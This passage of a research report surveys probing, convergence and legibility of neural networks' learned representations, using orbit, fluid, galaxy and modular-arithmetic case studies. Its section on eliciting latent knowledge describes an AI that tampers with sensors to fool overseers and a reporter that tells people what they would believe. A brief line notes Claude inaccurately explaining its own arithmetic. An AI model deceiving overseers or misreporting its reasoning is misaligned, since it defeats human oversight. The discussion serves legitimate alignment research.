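| 1 / (1/r + 1.16) | Rises, from 0.46 at distance 1 to 0.60 at distance 2 |
| sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)) | Rises until a distance of about 22 |
| 0.1/r² + sin(…) | Contains an inverse-square term |

In the first two formulas, gravity gets stronger as the planet moves away from its star. They count the third as a success, treating the sine as noise. But at distance 1, the inverse-square term contributes only 0.1, while a sine can be as large as 1. The published formula also leaves out what is inside the sine. The probe shows that the strength of the force can be roughly read from the frozen network, but not that the network contains Newton's formula.

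### The error bound

Internò and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect linear probes to work on networks that forecast well. Let s be a physical quantity that depends smoothly on the state x, and let Δs be its change over one time step. They derive

average squared error of the best linear probe for Δs ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The term with ε, the network's average squared forecast error, is there because a probe cannot read the right change from a network that predicts the wrong one. K measures how quickly the gradient of s changes from one state to another, and Var(x) is the spread of the states. Together they represent the cost of using the same weights everywhere. For a quantity such as momentum, which is a weighted sum of velocities, K is zero and that cost disappears. The last term comes from treating motion over a time step Δt as a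 straight line. Halving the step makes it about 16 times smaller.

The proof uses two linear approximations. Near any given state, Δs is approximately the gradient of s multiplied by the planet's movement, and the movement is approximately a linear function of the activations. The probe is fixed but the gradient varies from state to state, so the proof uses the average gradient over all states. The error comes from the difference between the local and average gradients, the network's forecast error, and the curvature that the linear approximations leave out.

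For gravity, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The gradient of the force's strength always points towards the star. These gradients cancel out over orbits in every orientation, so the probe in the proof would predict a constant force. K is also very large, because the second derivative of 1/r² is 6/r⁴, which is nearly 400 million times larger at 0.3 AU than at 42 AU. The proof also assumes that the network outputs a movement to add to the current position, but the orbit network chooses among coordinate bins. If the correlation of 0.91 holds up, it must have another explanation, perhaps that the network's non-linear layers compute something close to distance.

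The bound has the opposite weakness for quantities with little curvature. It guarantees that a probe can read any such quantity from the network, even one the network does not use in its forecast. A low probe error would then show only that the network predicts the motion well, which is already clear from its forecasts.

### Internal energy in three fluid simulations

To test their method beyond orbits, Internò and colleagues used astrophysical simulations of a two-dimensional turbulent layer of cooling gas, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. They trained four types of network to predict the next state of each simulation, then probed the networks for the gas's total internal energy. The table gives the average percentage error on unfamiliar conditions for each way of extracting the target quantity, with the orbit results for comparison.

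| System | Linear probe on raw inputs | Linear probe, network frozen | Flexible probe, network frozen | Last layer retrained | Whole network fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turbulent layer | 58.5 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 32.5 | 41.2 |
| Red supergiant | 88.2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| Supernova | 142.1 | 140.4 | 125.5 | 65.0 | 18.3 |
| Orbits (force) | 65.2 | 24.5 | 22.5 | 45.3 | 81.5 |

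The supernova results support part of their argument. All four networks forecast the supernova badly, and the frozen probe found almost no trace of the energy. Full fine-tuning still cut the average error to 18.3%, with widely varying results. The fine-tuned network must have learned most of what it needed from the new labels, so its success is weak evidence of what it had learned before. Researchers can check how much fine-tuning alone contributes by fine-tuning an untrained network in the same way, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello.

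The other two simulations do not support the claim that fine-tuning destroys physical knowledge. In the turbulent layer, full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.81 with the true energy, and the frozen probe reached 0.83. The two methods also had similar errors in the supergiant. Only the orbit experiment shows a collapse, so the damage may depend on the task and the fine-tuning data.

The turbulent layer is also a poor test of whether a network has discovered physics, because the network only had to preserve an input. In the simulated gas, internal energy per unit of volume is exactly 1.5 times the pressure, which is one of the network's four inputs. Symbolic regression on the probe's readings gave 1.48 times the pressure.

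The linear probe on the raw inputs did surprisingly badly, given that the answer is a multiple of one input. This is probably because it had a separate weight for each of the four quantities at every point of a 128 × 128 grid, and had to learn these 65,536 weights from nine simulations. The probe on the frozen network used the same small set of weights at every point and added up the results. A probe of that simpler kind on the raw inputs would have needed only a weight of 1.5 on pressure to be nearly exact.

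The supergiant is a somewhat harder case, because the researchers did not give the network the energy per unit of mass that defines the target. They found the formula 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the gas's speed towards or away from the star's centre. They interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of convection and say its units confirm this. But they had set the search to reject formulas with inconsistent units, so any term it returned would have had consistent units. Also, internal energy excludes the energy of the gas's bulk motion, so the term may be a proxy for something else that varies with the flow.

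Better forecasts also did not reliably make the energy easier for a probe to read. For the supergiant, two of the networks had forecast errors of 0.04 and 0.05 but probe errors above 90%. An older design had a worse forecast error, 0.09, but a probe error of only 25.6%. How a network processes its input evidently affects how easily a probe can read the energy, as well as how accurately the network predicts.

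### How the orbit findings fit together

The studies of orbits seem to contradict one another, but they looked at different networks in different places.

| Study | Network | What the researchers tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vafa and colleagues | Trained on 10 million systems, binned coordinates | Force predictions after fine-tuning | Poor, with no formula like Newton's |
| Liu and colleagues | The same network | Coordinates, read from the input layer | R² about 0.86 |
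| Liu and colleagues | New networks, continuous coordinates, one star mass | Force, read from the best layer | R² about 0.9 with 100 past positions, 0.999 with two |
| Internò and colleagues | Replication of the first network | Force, read from the tenth block | Correlation 0.91 |
| Christou and colleagues | Similar size, far less training | Acceleration, read from the frozen network | Error about 99% of that from always predicting zero |

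Liu and colleagues found only a blurred map of space in a network, while Internò and colleagues could read the force from a replica of it. The choice of layer probably explains the difference. Liu and colleagues examined the list of numbers stored for each coordinate bin, before any layer had processed it. Internò and colleagues found that the force became linearly readable only in the deeper layers. The network could therefore have a poor map at the input and a good one in later layers.

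The results from Internò and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues are also more similar than they look. A correlation of 0.91 means that the probe's readings, even after the best rescaling, account for about 83% of the variation in the force. That is less than the roughly 90% in Liu and colleagues' long-context networks, which they describe as Keplerian. The comparison is rough because the data differ, but by Liu and colleagues' standard the frozen orbit network would not count as Newtonian either.

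Christou and colleagues' negative result has several possible causes. Their networks were trained on about 1/500 as many sequences as the original network, so they may not have built the same internal quantities. Their stars also varied in mass by a factor of about 100, while Liu and colleagues' stars all had the same mass. Squared error gives most of the weight to the few planets closest to their stars, where acceleration is greatest, so a probe that did fairly well on ordinary orbits could still score badly.

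In their experiments, fine-tuning may have helped. When they read acceleration from frozen networks that used star-relative coordinates, the direction score was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect. After they fine-tuned these networks on 25 force labels per orbit, the score averaged 0.37, or 0.54 for the version trained to represent each body's motion consistently. The two tests used different orbits, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is no sign of the collapse that Internò and colleagues saw.

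The disagreement between Vafa and colleagues and Internò and colleagues remains even if both sets of measurements are right. Probing a frozen network tests whether a quantity can be read from its activations, while fine-tuning tests how the network extrapolates. A force could be readable from the activations even if the network learns the new task without using it.

### Changing the force inside a network

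None of these four studies reports changing a network's internal representation of force and checking whether the forecast changes accordingly. The evidence that any of the networks computes its forecasts from a force is therefore indirect, even for the two-position networks that Liu and colleagues call Newtonian.

Researchers could test whether the network uses the force or the ellipse by doubling the encoded force while leaving the encoded position and ellipse alone. The planet from the previous section, which moves around a circle of radius 1, should next appear at (0.980, 0.199). If the network calculates the next position from the force, gravity's contribution to the first coordinate doubles from −0.04 to −0.08, and the forecast becomes (0.940, 0.199). If it continues the ellipse, the forecast stays at (0.980, 0.199).

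The researchers would have to choose a simple form for the edit in advance and compare its effect with that of random edits of the same size. They would also need to try the reverse edit, changing the ellipse and leaving the force alone, because if the forecast didn't respond to the first edit, that edit may just have been in the wrong direction. If the forecast changed with the ellipse but not with the force, the force would be a by-product, readable only because the network tracks the planet's position.

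## Whether different networks converge on the same concepts

Researchers have so far had to examine orbit networks one at a time to see whether their concepts match human ones, and the answer has varied by network. This would matter less if capable networks tended to reach the same internal description of a domain, especially if humans used that description too. There are two opposing views on how likely this is.

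### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training tasks and kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, so a vision network and a language network that model their data well enough should both model the scene.

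The argument has three premises, none of which is about people. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so adding tasks narrows the choice. The second is that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. The third is that networks favour simple solutions among those that work.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more new tasks represented images more alike. They also compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the similarities between its representations of the captions matched those between the vision models' representations of the pictures. The researchers acknowledge that convergence may be limited because different senses carry different information. Touch conveys an object's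 shape but not its colour, so a network trained on touch may never fully match one trained on images.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference far away. For instance, a distant planet's orbit depends on the star's total mass and the position of its centre, and hardly at all on how the star's particles are arranged. According to the hypothesis, most systems have compact summaries of this kind, many different learners will discover them, and ordinary human concepts roughly correspond to them.

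### The case for fracture

Freeborn accepts that networks often learn real regularities but expects the result to look unlike a scientific theory. On his definition, a system understands a property of some domain if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the domain.
- The model tracks the property without memorising examples.
- Fixed rules, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model to the domain, for instance by turning a planet's position into numbers and the network's output back into a forecast.
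- The system can use the model to derive approximately correct predictions.

The ideal of scientific understanding requires more. A scientific theory is written in symbols that people can inspect, derives observations from something more basic, and covers many phenomena with a few principles. In what he calls the fractured understanding hypothesis, Freeborn argues that deep networks typically fall short in all three respects. Their internal variables do not match the natural variables of the domain, they do not derive regularities from deeper ones, and they cover the domain with many local rules that do little to support one another.

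He works through four cases, including modular addition and Othello, which he counts as successes. In another case, a network learned a doughnut-shaped surface from the values of a function at separate points in space. It built the surface out of flat pieces but got the number of holes right, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

The remaining case uses Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One version of the system fitted the planet's position in the sky directly to the date. It captured real patterns, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but it had no variable for the shape of the orbit. The other version had to base its predictions on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and it had Kepler's law of equal areas built in. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity (0 for a circle) at 0.096 and its period at 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687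 days.

The comparison shows that what a system finds depends heavily on the variables available to it. But it is weak evidence about what networks discover, because the second version could only have found an ellipse. Freeborn says it is debatable how far this counts as understanding by the network rather than by the structure built around it.

He gives three reasons to expect fragments. A large network can fit the same data with one general rule or with a patchwork of fragments. Training improves the network in small steps, which often reach a patchwork first. Once the patchwork gives accurate answers, there is little pressure to reorganise it unless something like weight decay favours simpler solutions. He also cites the fractured entangled representation hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues (2025). They propose that even when a network's outputs are excellent, conventional training can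 split one ability into redundant, disconnected fragments and mix these with fragments of other abilities. This makes it hard to change one ability without disturbing others.

The two camps disagree most clearly about whether scale will reduce fragmentation. If Huh and colleagues are right, larger networks trained on more tasks should be less fragmented, because fewer fragmented solutions will work for every task. Freeborn expects fragments to persist wherever they predict well enough. But he hypothesizes only that understanding is *often* fractured, so a few unified networks cannot refute his hypothesis. Evidence that networks resemble one another does not refute it either, because they could all be fractured in the same way.

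### Measuring similarity between networks

The 40th activation in one network has no natural counterpart in another, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead. They feed the same inputs to both networks and check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other.

A local measure looks only at each input's k nearest neighbours, the inputs with the most similar activations. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of input i in networks A and B, then

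neighbour overlap = average over inputs of (number of inputs in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k

The most common global measure is centred kernel alignment, used in the previous section to compare a network before and after fine-tuning. It takes all pairs of inputs into account, including very dissimilar ones.

Both measures need a baseline, because unrelated networks can score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that kernel alignment rises with the number of activations d even when two networks have nothing in common. If all the activations are independent random numbers, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs. Two unrelated networks would therefore score about 0.5 with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 activations. The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, or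 about 1% for ten neighbours and the same 1,024 inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

The remedy is to shuffle one network's inputs, so that its activations for one picture are paired with the other network's activations for a different picture, and to repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. Only a score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones counts as similarity. After this correction, most of the global convergence reported in earlier studies disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between these neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore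 propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not measure the method a network uses. For example, two networks could both add modulo 7 with the clock algorithm, one using only frequency 1 and the other only frequency 2. A person would say that they add in the same way, but they arrange the numbers differently. In the first, the nearest neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4. In the second, the numbers go round the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the nearest neighbours of 3 are 6 and 0. No number has a nearest neighbour in common between the two networks, so neighbour overlap is 0, below the chance level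 of one third. Kernel alignment is also 0, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

Networks that use different methods can also have matching number vectors. A clock network and a pizza network with the same frequencies place the numbers on identical circles, so their number vectors can match perfectly even though the networks then process them differently. McCracken and colleagues claim that networks share one abstract algorithm for modular addition. Scores that compare number vectors cannot confirm or refute this claim, because it is about the method.

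### Galaxies through different instruments

Astronomy is a good test of convergence because telescopes observe the same galaxies in different ways, and astronomers have independent estimates of the galaxies' physical properties. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) used eleven families of networks, with roughly ten million to tens of billions of parameters. All but two had learned mainly from everyday images, video or text. The revised version uses Gröger and colleagues' calibrated measures.

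The researchers fitted linear probes for three properties of 45,000 galaxies: stellar mass, the rate of star formation relative to that mass, and redshift, which indicates distance. Larger networks tended to do better, with a rank correlation between size and average probe score of 0.59 for optical images from a ground-based telescope and 0.51 for infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). The one family trained mainly on galaxy images did not stand out.

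Networks whose activations let probes recover more physics also overlapped more in which galaxies they represented as similar. The correlation between probe scores and neighbour overlap was 0.68 to 0.72 within families of networks and about 0.45 across different designs. Kernel alignment showed no significant trend in either test. These results fit the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis better than the Platonic one.

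The effect of size on agreement was less consistent. Moving to a larger network or pair of networks raised neighbour overlap in 60 of 96 comparisons, where chance would give 48. In the DINOv3 family, it did so in only 9 of 27. The smaller DINOv3 networks are trained to imitate the largest one, and the larger of them resembled that network more and the other families less. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of their later tests, including those that gave the correlations above, so those correlations describe networks that had already shown the expected trend.

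They also found that better networks agreed more closely with a network trained only on spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. They argue that this agreement must come from shared physics, because images and spectra have almost no low-level statistics in common. But a galaxy's colour in an image depends on its spectrum, so colour alone could explain the agreement.

A follow-up study, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), partly answers this objection. When the researchers removed the influence of brightness, redshift and one measure of colour, most of the agreement about neighbours remained. They also examined every layer of 36 networks and found significant agreement between instruments in at least one layer in all 139 comparisons. Agreement did not generally increase with depth, and larger networks did not agree more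 once the researchers controlled for the number of activations and the type of design.

They then tested whether this agreement is useful to scientists. For each of 31 networks, they fitted a linear probe to estimate redshift from the network's activations for optical images and applied it unchanged to its activations for JWST images, and vice versa.

| Test of the redshift probe | Average R² | Range |
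| --- | --- | --- |
| Same instrument | 0.50 | Positive for every network |
| Other instrument | −2.98 (median −1.43) | Negative for every network, in both directions |

An R² of −1.43 means that the probe's squared error was 2.43 times that of guessing the average redshift every time. The probe did not transfer even though both sets of activations came from one network processing the same galaxies, and the galaxies' neighbours in the two sets overlapped significantly. If one network does not encode redshift the same way for images from two cameras, similar neighbourhoods in two different networks are weak evidence that they share the concept.

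Part of this failure may be superficial. If JWST images shift all of a network's activations by the same amount, the probe's redshift estimates will be off by the same constant for every galaxy, even if the direction that encodes redshift is unchanged. Refitting only the probe's constant term would show how much of the error comes from this shift.

Choosing a layer by its agreement between instruments also worked badly. In all eight comparisons, that layer predicted a physical property less accurately than a layer chosen using known values, with an R² that was 0.06 to 3.62 lower. The review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* likewise finds that clear demonstrations of transfer between instruments, populations and tasks are still rare in astronomy.

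Duraphe and colleagues cite reports of alignment in models of matter, including chemical language models and networks that predict how atoms interact. Their own results suggest that these findings also need to be checked by testing whether one probe for a physical quantity works on both representations.

### A theorem on many tasks and simple solutions

These experiments can show that networks agree, but they don't explain why networks should recover the true variables behind their data. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* that networks will do so under certain conditions. Hidden variables z generate the data x, and a network learns the world model if its representation recovers z, up to a simple change such as reordering the variables. Many other sets of variables generally fit the data equally well, so the proof relies on a preference for simple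 solutions.

The researchers measure simplicity by degree. They treat every variable as +1 or −1, so any function can be written as a weighted sum of products of variables. Its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one product, so z₁ + z₂ has degree 1 and z₁z₂ has degree 2. They assume training finds the solution with the lowest total degree, counting the step from data to representation and the steps from representation to answers.

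With a single task, an intermediate representation never lowers the total, so nothing favours learning the hidden variables. With many tasks, the representation adds to the total only once and can reduce what each task that uses it adds. The shared representation lowers the total when these reductions sum to more than d², where d is now the number of hidden variables.

That still leaves open which representation wins. Suppose that there are two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, and that a rival representation uses u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₁z₂. The rival contains the same information, since z₂ = u₁u₂. The table gives the degree of three tasks in each:

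| Quantity to predict | Using z₁ and z₂ | Using u₁ and u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 1 |

If all three tasks are equally common, neither representation is simpler overall. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when tasks are completely random, every representation that keeps all the information is equally simple. But if tasks that are simple in terms of z are even slightly more common, z is simpler overall. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers the hidden variables exactly, except that their order and signs may differ.

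The result depends on the network's design, because a function that is simple for one design can be complicated for another. In a small experiment on thrown and colliding objects, the researchers replaced half of a transformer's usual non-linear steps with x and x², functions better suited to the laws of motion. The modified transformer's error on unfamiliar speeds and sizes was less than half the original's.

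Neither of this report's test cases meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the hidden variables and the data determine each other. In modular addition, the sum does not determine the pair, since 113 different pairs share each sum when p = 113. The variables a and b do determine the input, but the network already receives them. The theorem also requires many tasks, and modular addition is only one unless we count each possible answer as a separate task. Even then, whether the sum is 50 depends in a complicated way on the sum's binary digits, while on a circle each answer's score is a simple weighted sum of two coordinates. The weight-decay explanation fits this case better because it does not require many tasks or a particular set of variables.

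The orbit networks come no closer, because Newton's state includes a light planet's mass, which the network cannot recover from positions. The main training task was also just forecasting, for which Kepler's variables are enough. The theorem suggests training one network on many questions that are simple in terms of masses, positions and velocities, such as the force on the planet, its energy, and its path after the star becomes heavier. The theorem does not guarantee that this would work, because it covers an idealised learner with unlimited tasks, and Zhang and colleagues still require some tasks of degree 1, where the hidden variables themselves are outputs.

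### From agreement among networks to agreement with people

If many different networks reach the same representation, it doesn't necessarily follow that the world led them to it. Even if it did, people may not have reached the same representation, although they learn from the same world.

Networks may converge because their data or training was similar. DINOv3's smaller networks, for example, resemble their teacher network because they were trained to imitate it. Networks' training data can also have the same gaps. Borrell and colleagues found that the directions for stellar mass and redshift were related in the same way across their networks. They attribute this mainly to a gap in the data. Telescopes miss faint galaxies, so the distant ones in a catalogue tend to be massive. Some of the similarity may also come from the probes rather than the networks, because all the probes were fitted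 to the same galaxies, and probes for two correlated quantities tend to point in related directions in almost any representation.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activations depend on the inputs used in the comparison as well as on the network, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain why their activations are similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that networks represent reality, since the networks could have learned the same spurious correlation.

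Shuffling the inputs rules out agreement by chance, but not agreement that arises from what the networks share, including their data. A better test would compare networks trained on different data with different methods, using inputs on which the likely shortcuts give different answers. The comparison between images and spectra partly does this, since the networks differ in both data and design.

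Even when different networks converge on a correct concept, their agreement does not show that people share it. In modular addition, for example, the networks converged on representing numbers as points on circles, a method unfamiliar to people who add and then subtract p.

For images, there is direct evidence that networks and people share a sense of similarity. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which the two gave similar judgments of which pictures look alike, even when the networks had not been trained to imitate people. This evidence is less relevant to laws of nature, which often group things that look nothing alike, such as a falling cannonball and the Moon.

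Planetary orbits show how agreement between networks could mislead researchers. Suppose they trained a hundred transformers on exact ellipses, giving each a hundred past positions to work from. If Liu and colleagues are right, most of the transformers would favour Kepler's solution, and they might well resemble one another closely. They would then agree on a human concept, but anyone who took their agreement as evidence that they had learned Newton's law would be wrong.

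## Making learned representations legible to people

Neural networks do not reliably learn human concepts on their own, so understanding what a network has learned requires translating its internal variables into human concepts. A representation is legible to the extent that a person can say what it encodes and use that description to predict the network's behaviour.

Some translations are easy. Suppose an orbit network represents a planet's ellipse and someone wants to know the force on the planet. If the ellipse has half-length a and eccentricity e, and θ is the planet's angle from its closest approach, its distance from the star is

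r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

With GM = 1, the force per unit of mass is 1/r². For a = 1 and e = 0.5, it falls from 4 at the closest point to 0.44 at the farthest. Two short formulas turn Kepler's description into Newton's, but other networks' representations may not have a translation this short, or any faithful translation that a person could follow.

### Ontology identification

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treat this as a central problem in overseeing AI. They imagine an automated vault that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A network that correctly predicts the misleading video must represent the tampering in some form,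 even though the video doesn't show it.

The vault's owners could train an extra component, called a reporter, to answer questions using the network's activations. But they can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those. A direct translator converts the network's variables into human ones. For example, if the network records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. The two give different answers only when people are wrong, and if the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator.

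Neptune's gravity pulled on Uranus long before anyone discovered Neptune in 1846. Suppose a network had forecast Uranus's path correctly in 1800 and so contained some trace of the undiscovered planet. If someone had asked what was pulling on Uranus, a direct translator would have reported an extra body. A human simulator would have listed the Sun and the known planets, and astronomers would have accepted the answer. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 is a real example of an answer that imitates human explanations instead of describing the computation.

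Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification for the case where the network reasons with a probabilistic model that differs from the human one, and the main difficulty is finding how the two correspond. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, likewise describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues worry less about a network that represents atoms where people think of objects than about "messy" mismatches, in which the network's computation contains nothing people would recognise as an abstraction and may have no short explanation.

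Penalising complicated reporters does not solve the problem. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, and the size of that model does not depend on the network. A direct translator may need to become more complicated as the network grows, so imitating people could be simpler than translating if the network is large enough. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse work the network has already done, but they found no version that works in every case.

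People can sometimes check what a network does without translating its representations. Astronomers can compare an orbit forecast with the sky without knowing whether the network uses ellipses or forces. The equivalent in the vault would be installing more cameras and sensors. Christiano and colleagues support doing so but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the sensors. They also consider it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

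Their reply is strong for systems that search for plans that look good to the people checking them. It is much weaker for an orbit network, because nothing selects its forecasts for looking right to astronomers. But even with an orbit network, checking a forecast against the outcome comes too late if the forecast is of something people want to prevent.

### Changing the reader's basis

A network can look opaque because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used every available Fourier frequency, whereas they use only a handful for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the difference comes from the order in which researchers listed the numbers.

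As the earlier example of 2 × 6 modulo 7 showed, one can multiply numbers by adding their exponents as powers of 3. These exponents are called discrete logarithms. A network can therefore multiply with the clock algorithm if it places each number on a circle at 60° times its exponent:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
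| Angle | 0° | 120° | 60° | 240° | 300° | 180° |
| Cosine | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

For 4 × 5, the angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 6. This is correct because 20 is 6 more than 14.

From left to right, the cosines jump up and down. When the numbers are put in order of exponent (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), the cosines are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and they form a single smooth wave. A Fourier transform in the ordinary order splits this one circle equally among all three frequencies available modulo 7. The split is exactly even for every prime, by a classical result in number theory. A network that uses only a few circles of exponents will therefore seem to use every frequency.

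Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' network to multiply modulo 113, then analysed it with the numbers in ordinary order and in exponent order. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.07 in the ordinary order to 0.58 in the exponent order, where only four frequencies stood out. In the exponent order, 96.9% of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their signal at a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order.

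If researchers could reorder the numbers however they liked, they could make almost any network look simple. Here they have very little freedom, because they can choose only among 48 bases modulo 113, and changing the base just renames the frequencies. The evidence that the network depends on these frequencies is weaker, because Nguyen does not report deleting them, whereas Nanda and colleagues did this for addition. The pattern also appeared in only about 80% of runs with different random starting weights.

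The method requires someone to know the right basis. Number theorists had understood discrete logarithms for two centuries, so Nguyen had a natural order to try. Nguyen also trained a transformer that computes powers modulo 41 with perfect accuracy, but has not yet worked out how it does so.

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, started with three textbook concepts from group theory and looked for traces of them in neural networks. They trained the networks on modular addition, on reorderings of objects, and on the rotations and reflections of polygons.

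One was commutativity, the fact that a + b equals b + a. During training, the networks' answers to a + b and b + a came to agree sooner than their answers to other pairs with equal sums. For a number that never appeared in training, the two answers still agreed more often than chance, but not reliably. The researchers conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one. The transformers' design may have helped, because apart from a position marker, a transformer uses the same vector for a number in either position.

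They found no sign that networks treat 0, the identity element in addition, as special. Sums with 0 were no easier than others, and the networks could not reliably add 0 to a number missing from training, which a person could do with any unfamiliar symbol. A network that uses the clock algorithm would not need a separate concept of 0, because 0 is just the point at angle 0 on its circles and the general method already gives the right answer.

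A subgroup is a smaller set in which combining any two members always gives another member, such as the even numbers modulo 100. Linear probes were generally better at detecting whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup than whether both belonged to a random set of the same size. In some accurate networks, however, the probes did little better than guessing. For reorderings of five objects, probes could detect the subgroup of even reorderings in transformers that took more than 100 epochs to learn the task, but not in those that took 20 to 50. So two equally accurate networks may not be equally legible in terms of subgroups.

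Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided the main difficulty, which is knowing what to look for.

### Finding features in galaxy images

Sparse autoencoders do not require a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features out of a large learned set:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction for a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for a given input. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, in the hope that each direction will stand for a single concept. People still have to work out what the concept is, usually by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most.

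*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) applied this method to two networks that process images from the Euclid space telescope. One learned to predict volunteers' answers in Galaxy Zoo, a project that classifies galaxies through a tree of questions about their shape. The other learned without labels, by filling in images with 90% of their area hidden.

For comparison, the researchers also used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. They measured how strongly each feature correlated with the Galaxy Zoo category it matched best:

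| Features | Network trained on volunteers' answers | Network trained to fill in images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 5 from PCA | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Top 5 from the sparse autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Top 64 from PCA | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Top 64 from the sparse autoencoder | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Random features | 0.04 | 0.007 |

In the network trained on volunteers' answers, PCA gave the best match for the first few features, but the sparse autoencoder produced many more that matched a category at least moderately. It also found features that the Galaxy Zoo questions don't cover, such as dust lanes in galaxies seen edge-on and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. These are new only relative to the questionnaire. Astronomers already know about dust lanes, for example, so the network had learned a human concept that its training labels didn't include.

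The other network's higher correlations are less impressive than they look because most of its best-matched categories were image defects, such as the glare of bright stars. Wu and Walmsley report that some features in both networks remained hard to interpret. They also point out that a feature that matches no category might be a discovery or a mix of unrelated things, and the correlations can't distinguish the two. They did not test whether changing a feature changes a network's predictions.

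Wu (2025) avoids that last problem in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* by building the sparse features into the network. Just before the output, the network keeps the four strongest of 512 features and sets the rest to zero. Its prediction is a weighted sum of those four, so they determine the output.

One version estimated a galaxy's metallicity, the amount of oxygen relative to hydrogen in its gas, from an image. Two features were enough for a typical error of 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or about 22%. An ordinary network's error was 0.085. Astronomers can write the estimate as a short equation:

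metallicity ≈ constant + w₁ × (red galaxy with a bright core) + w₂ × (blue disc seen edge-on)

The red feature goes with high metallicity and the blue one with low metallicity.

The equation also exposed a flaw in the data. Our viewing angle can't affect a galaxy's chemistry, but it does affect the measurement. The instrument collects light from a small area, which includes more of a disc's metal-poor outskirts when the disc is edge-on. The network had learned this bias along with real properties of galaxies, and a researcher could notice it because the features were readable.

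However, only the last step is this simple. Many ordinary layers compute each feature from the pixels. "Blue disc seen edge-on" is a person's description of the images that activate one feature most strongly, and someone who knows the equation could still be wrong about which unusual galaxies will activate that feature.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

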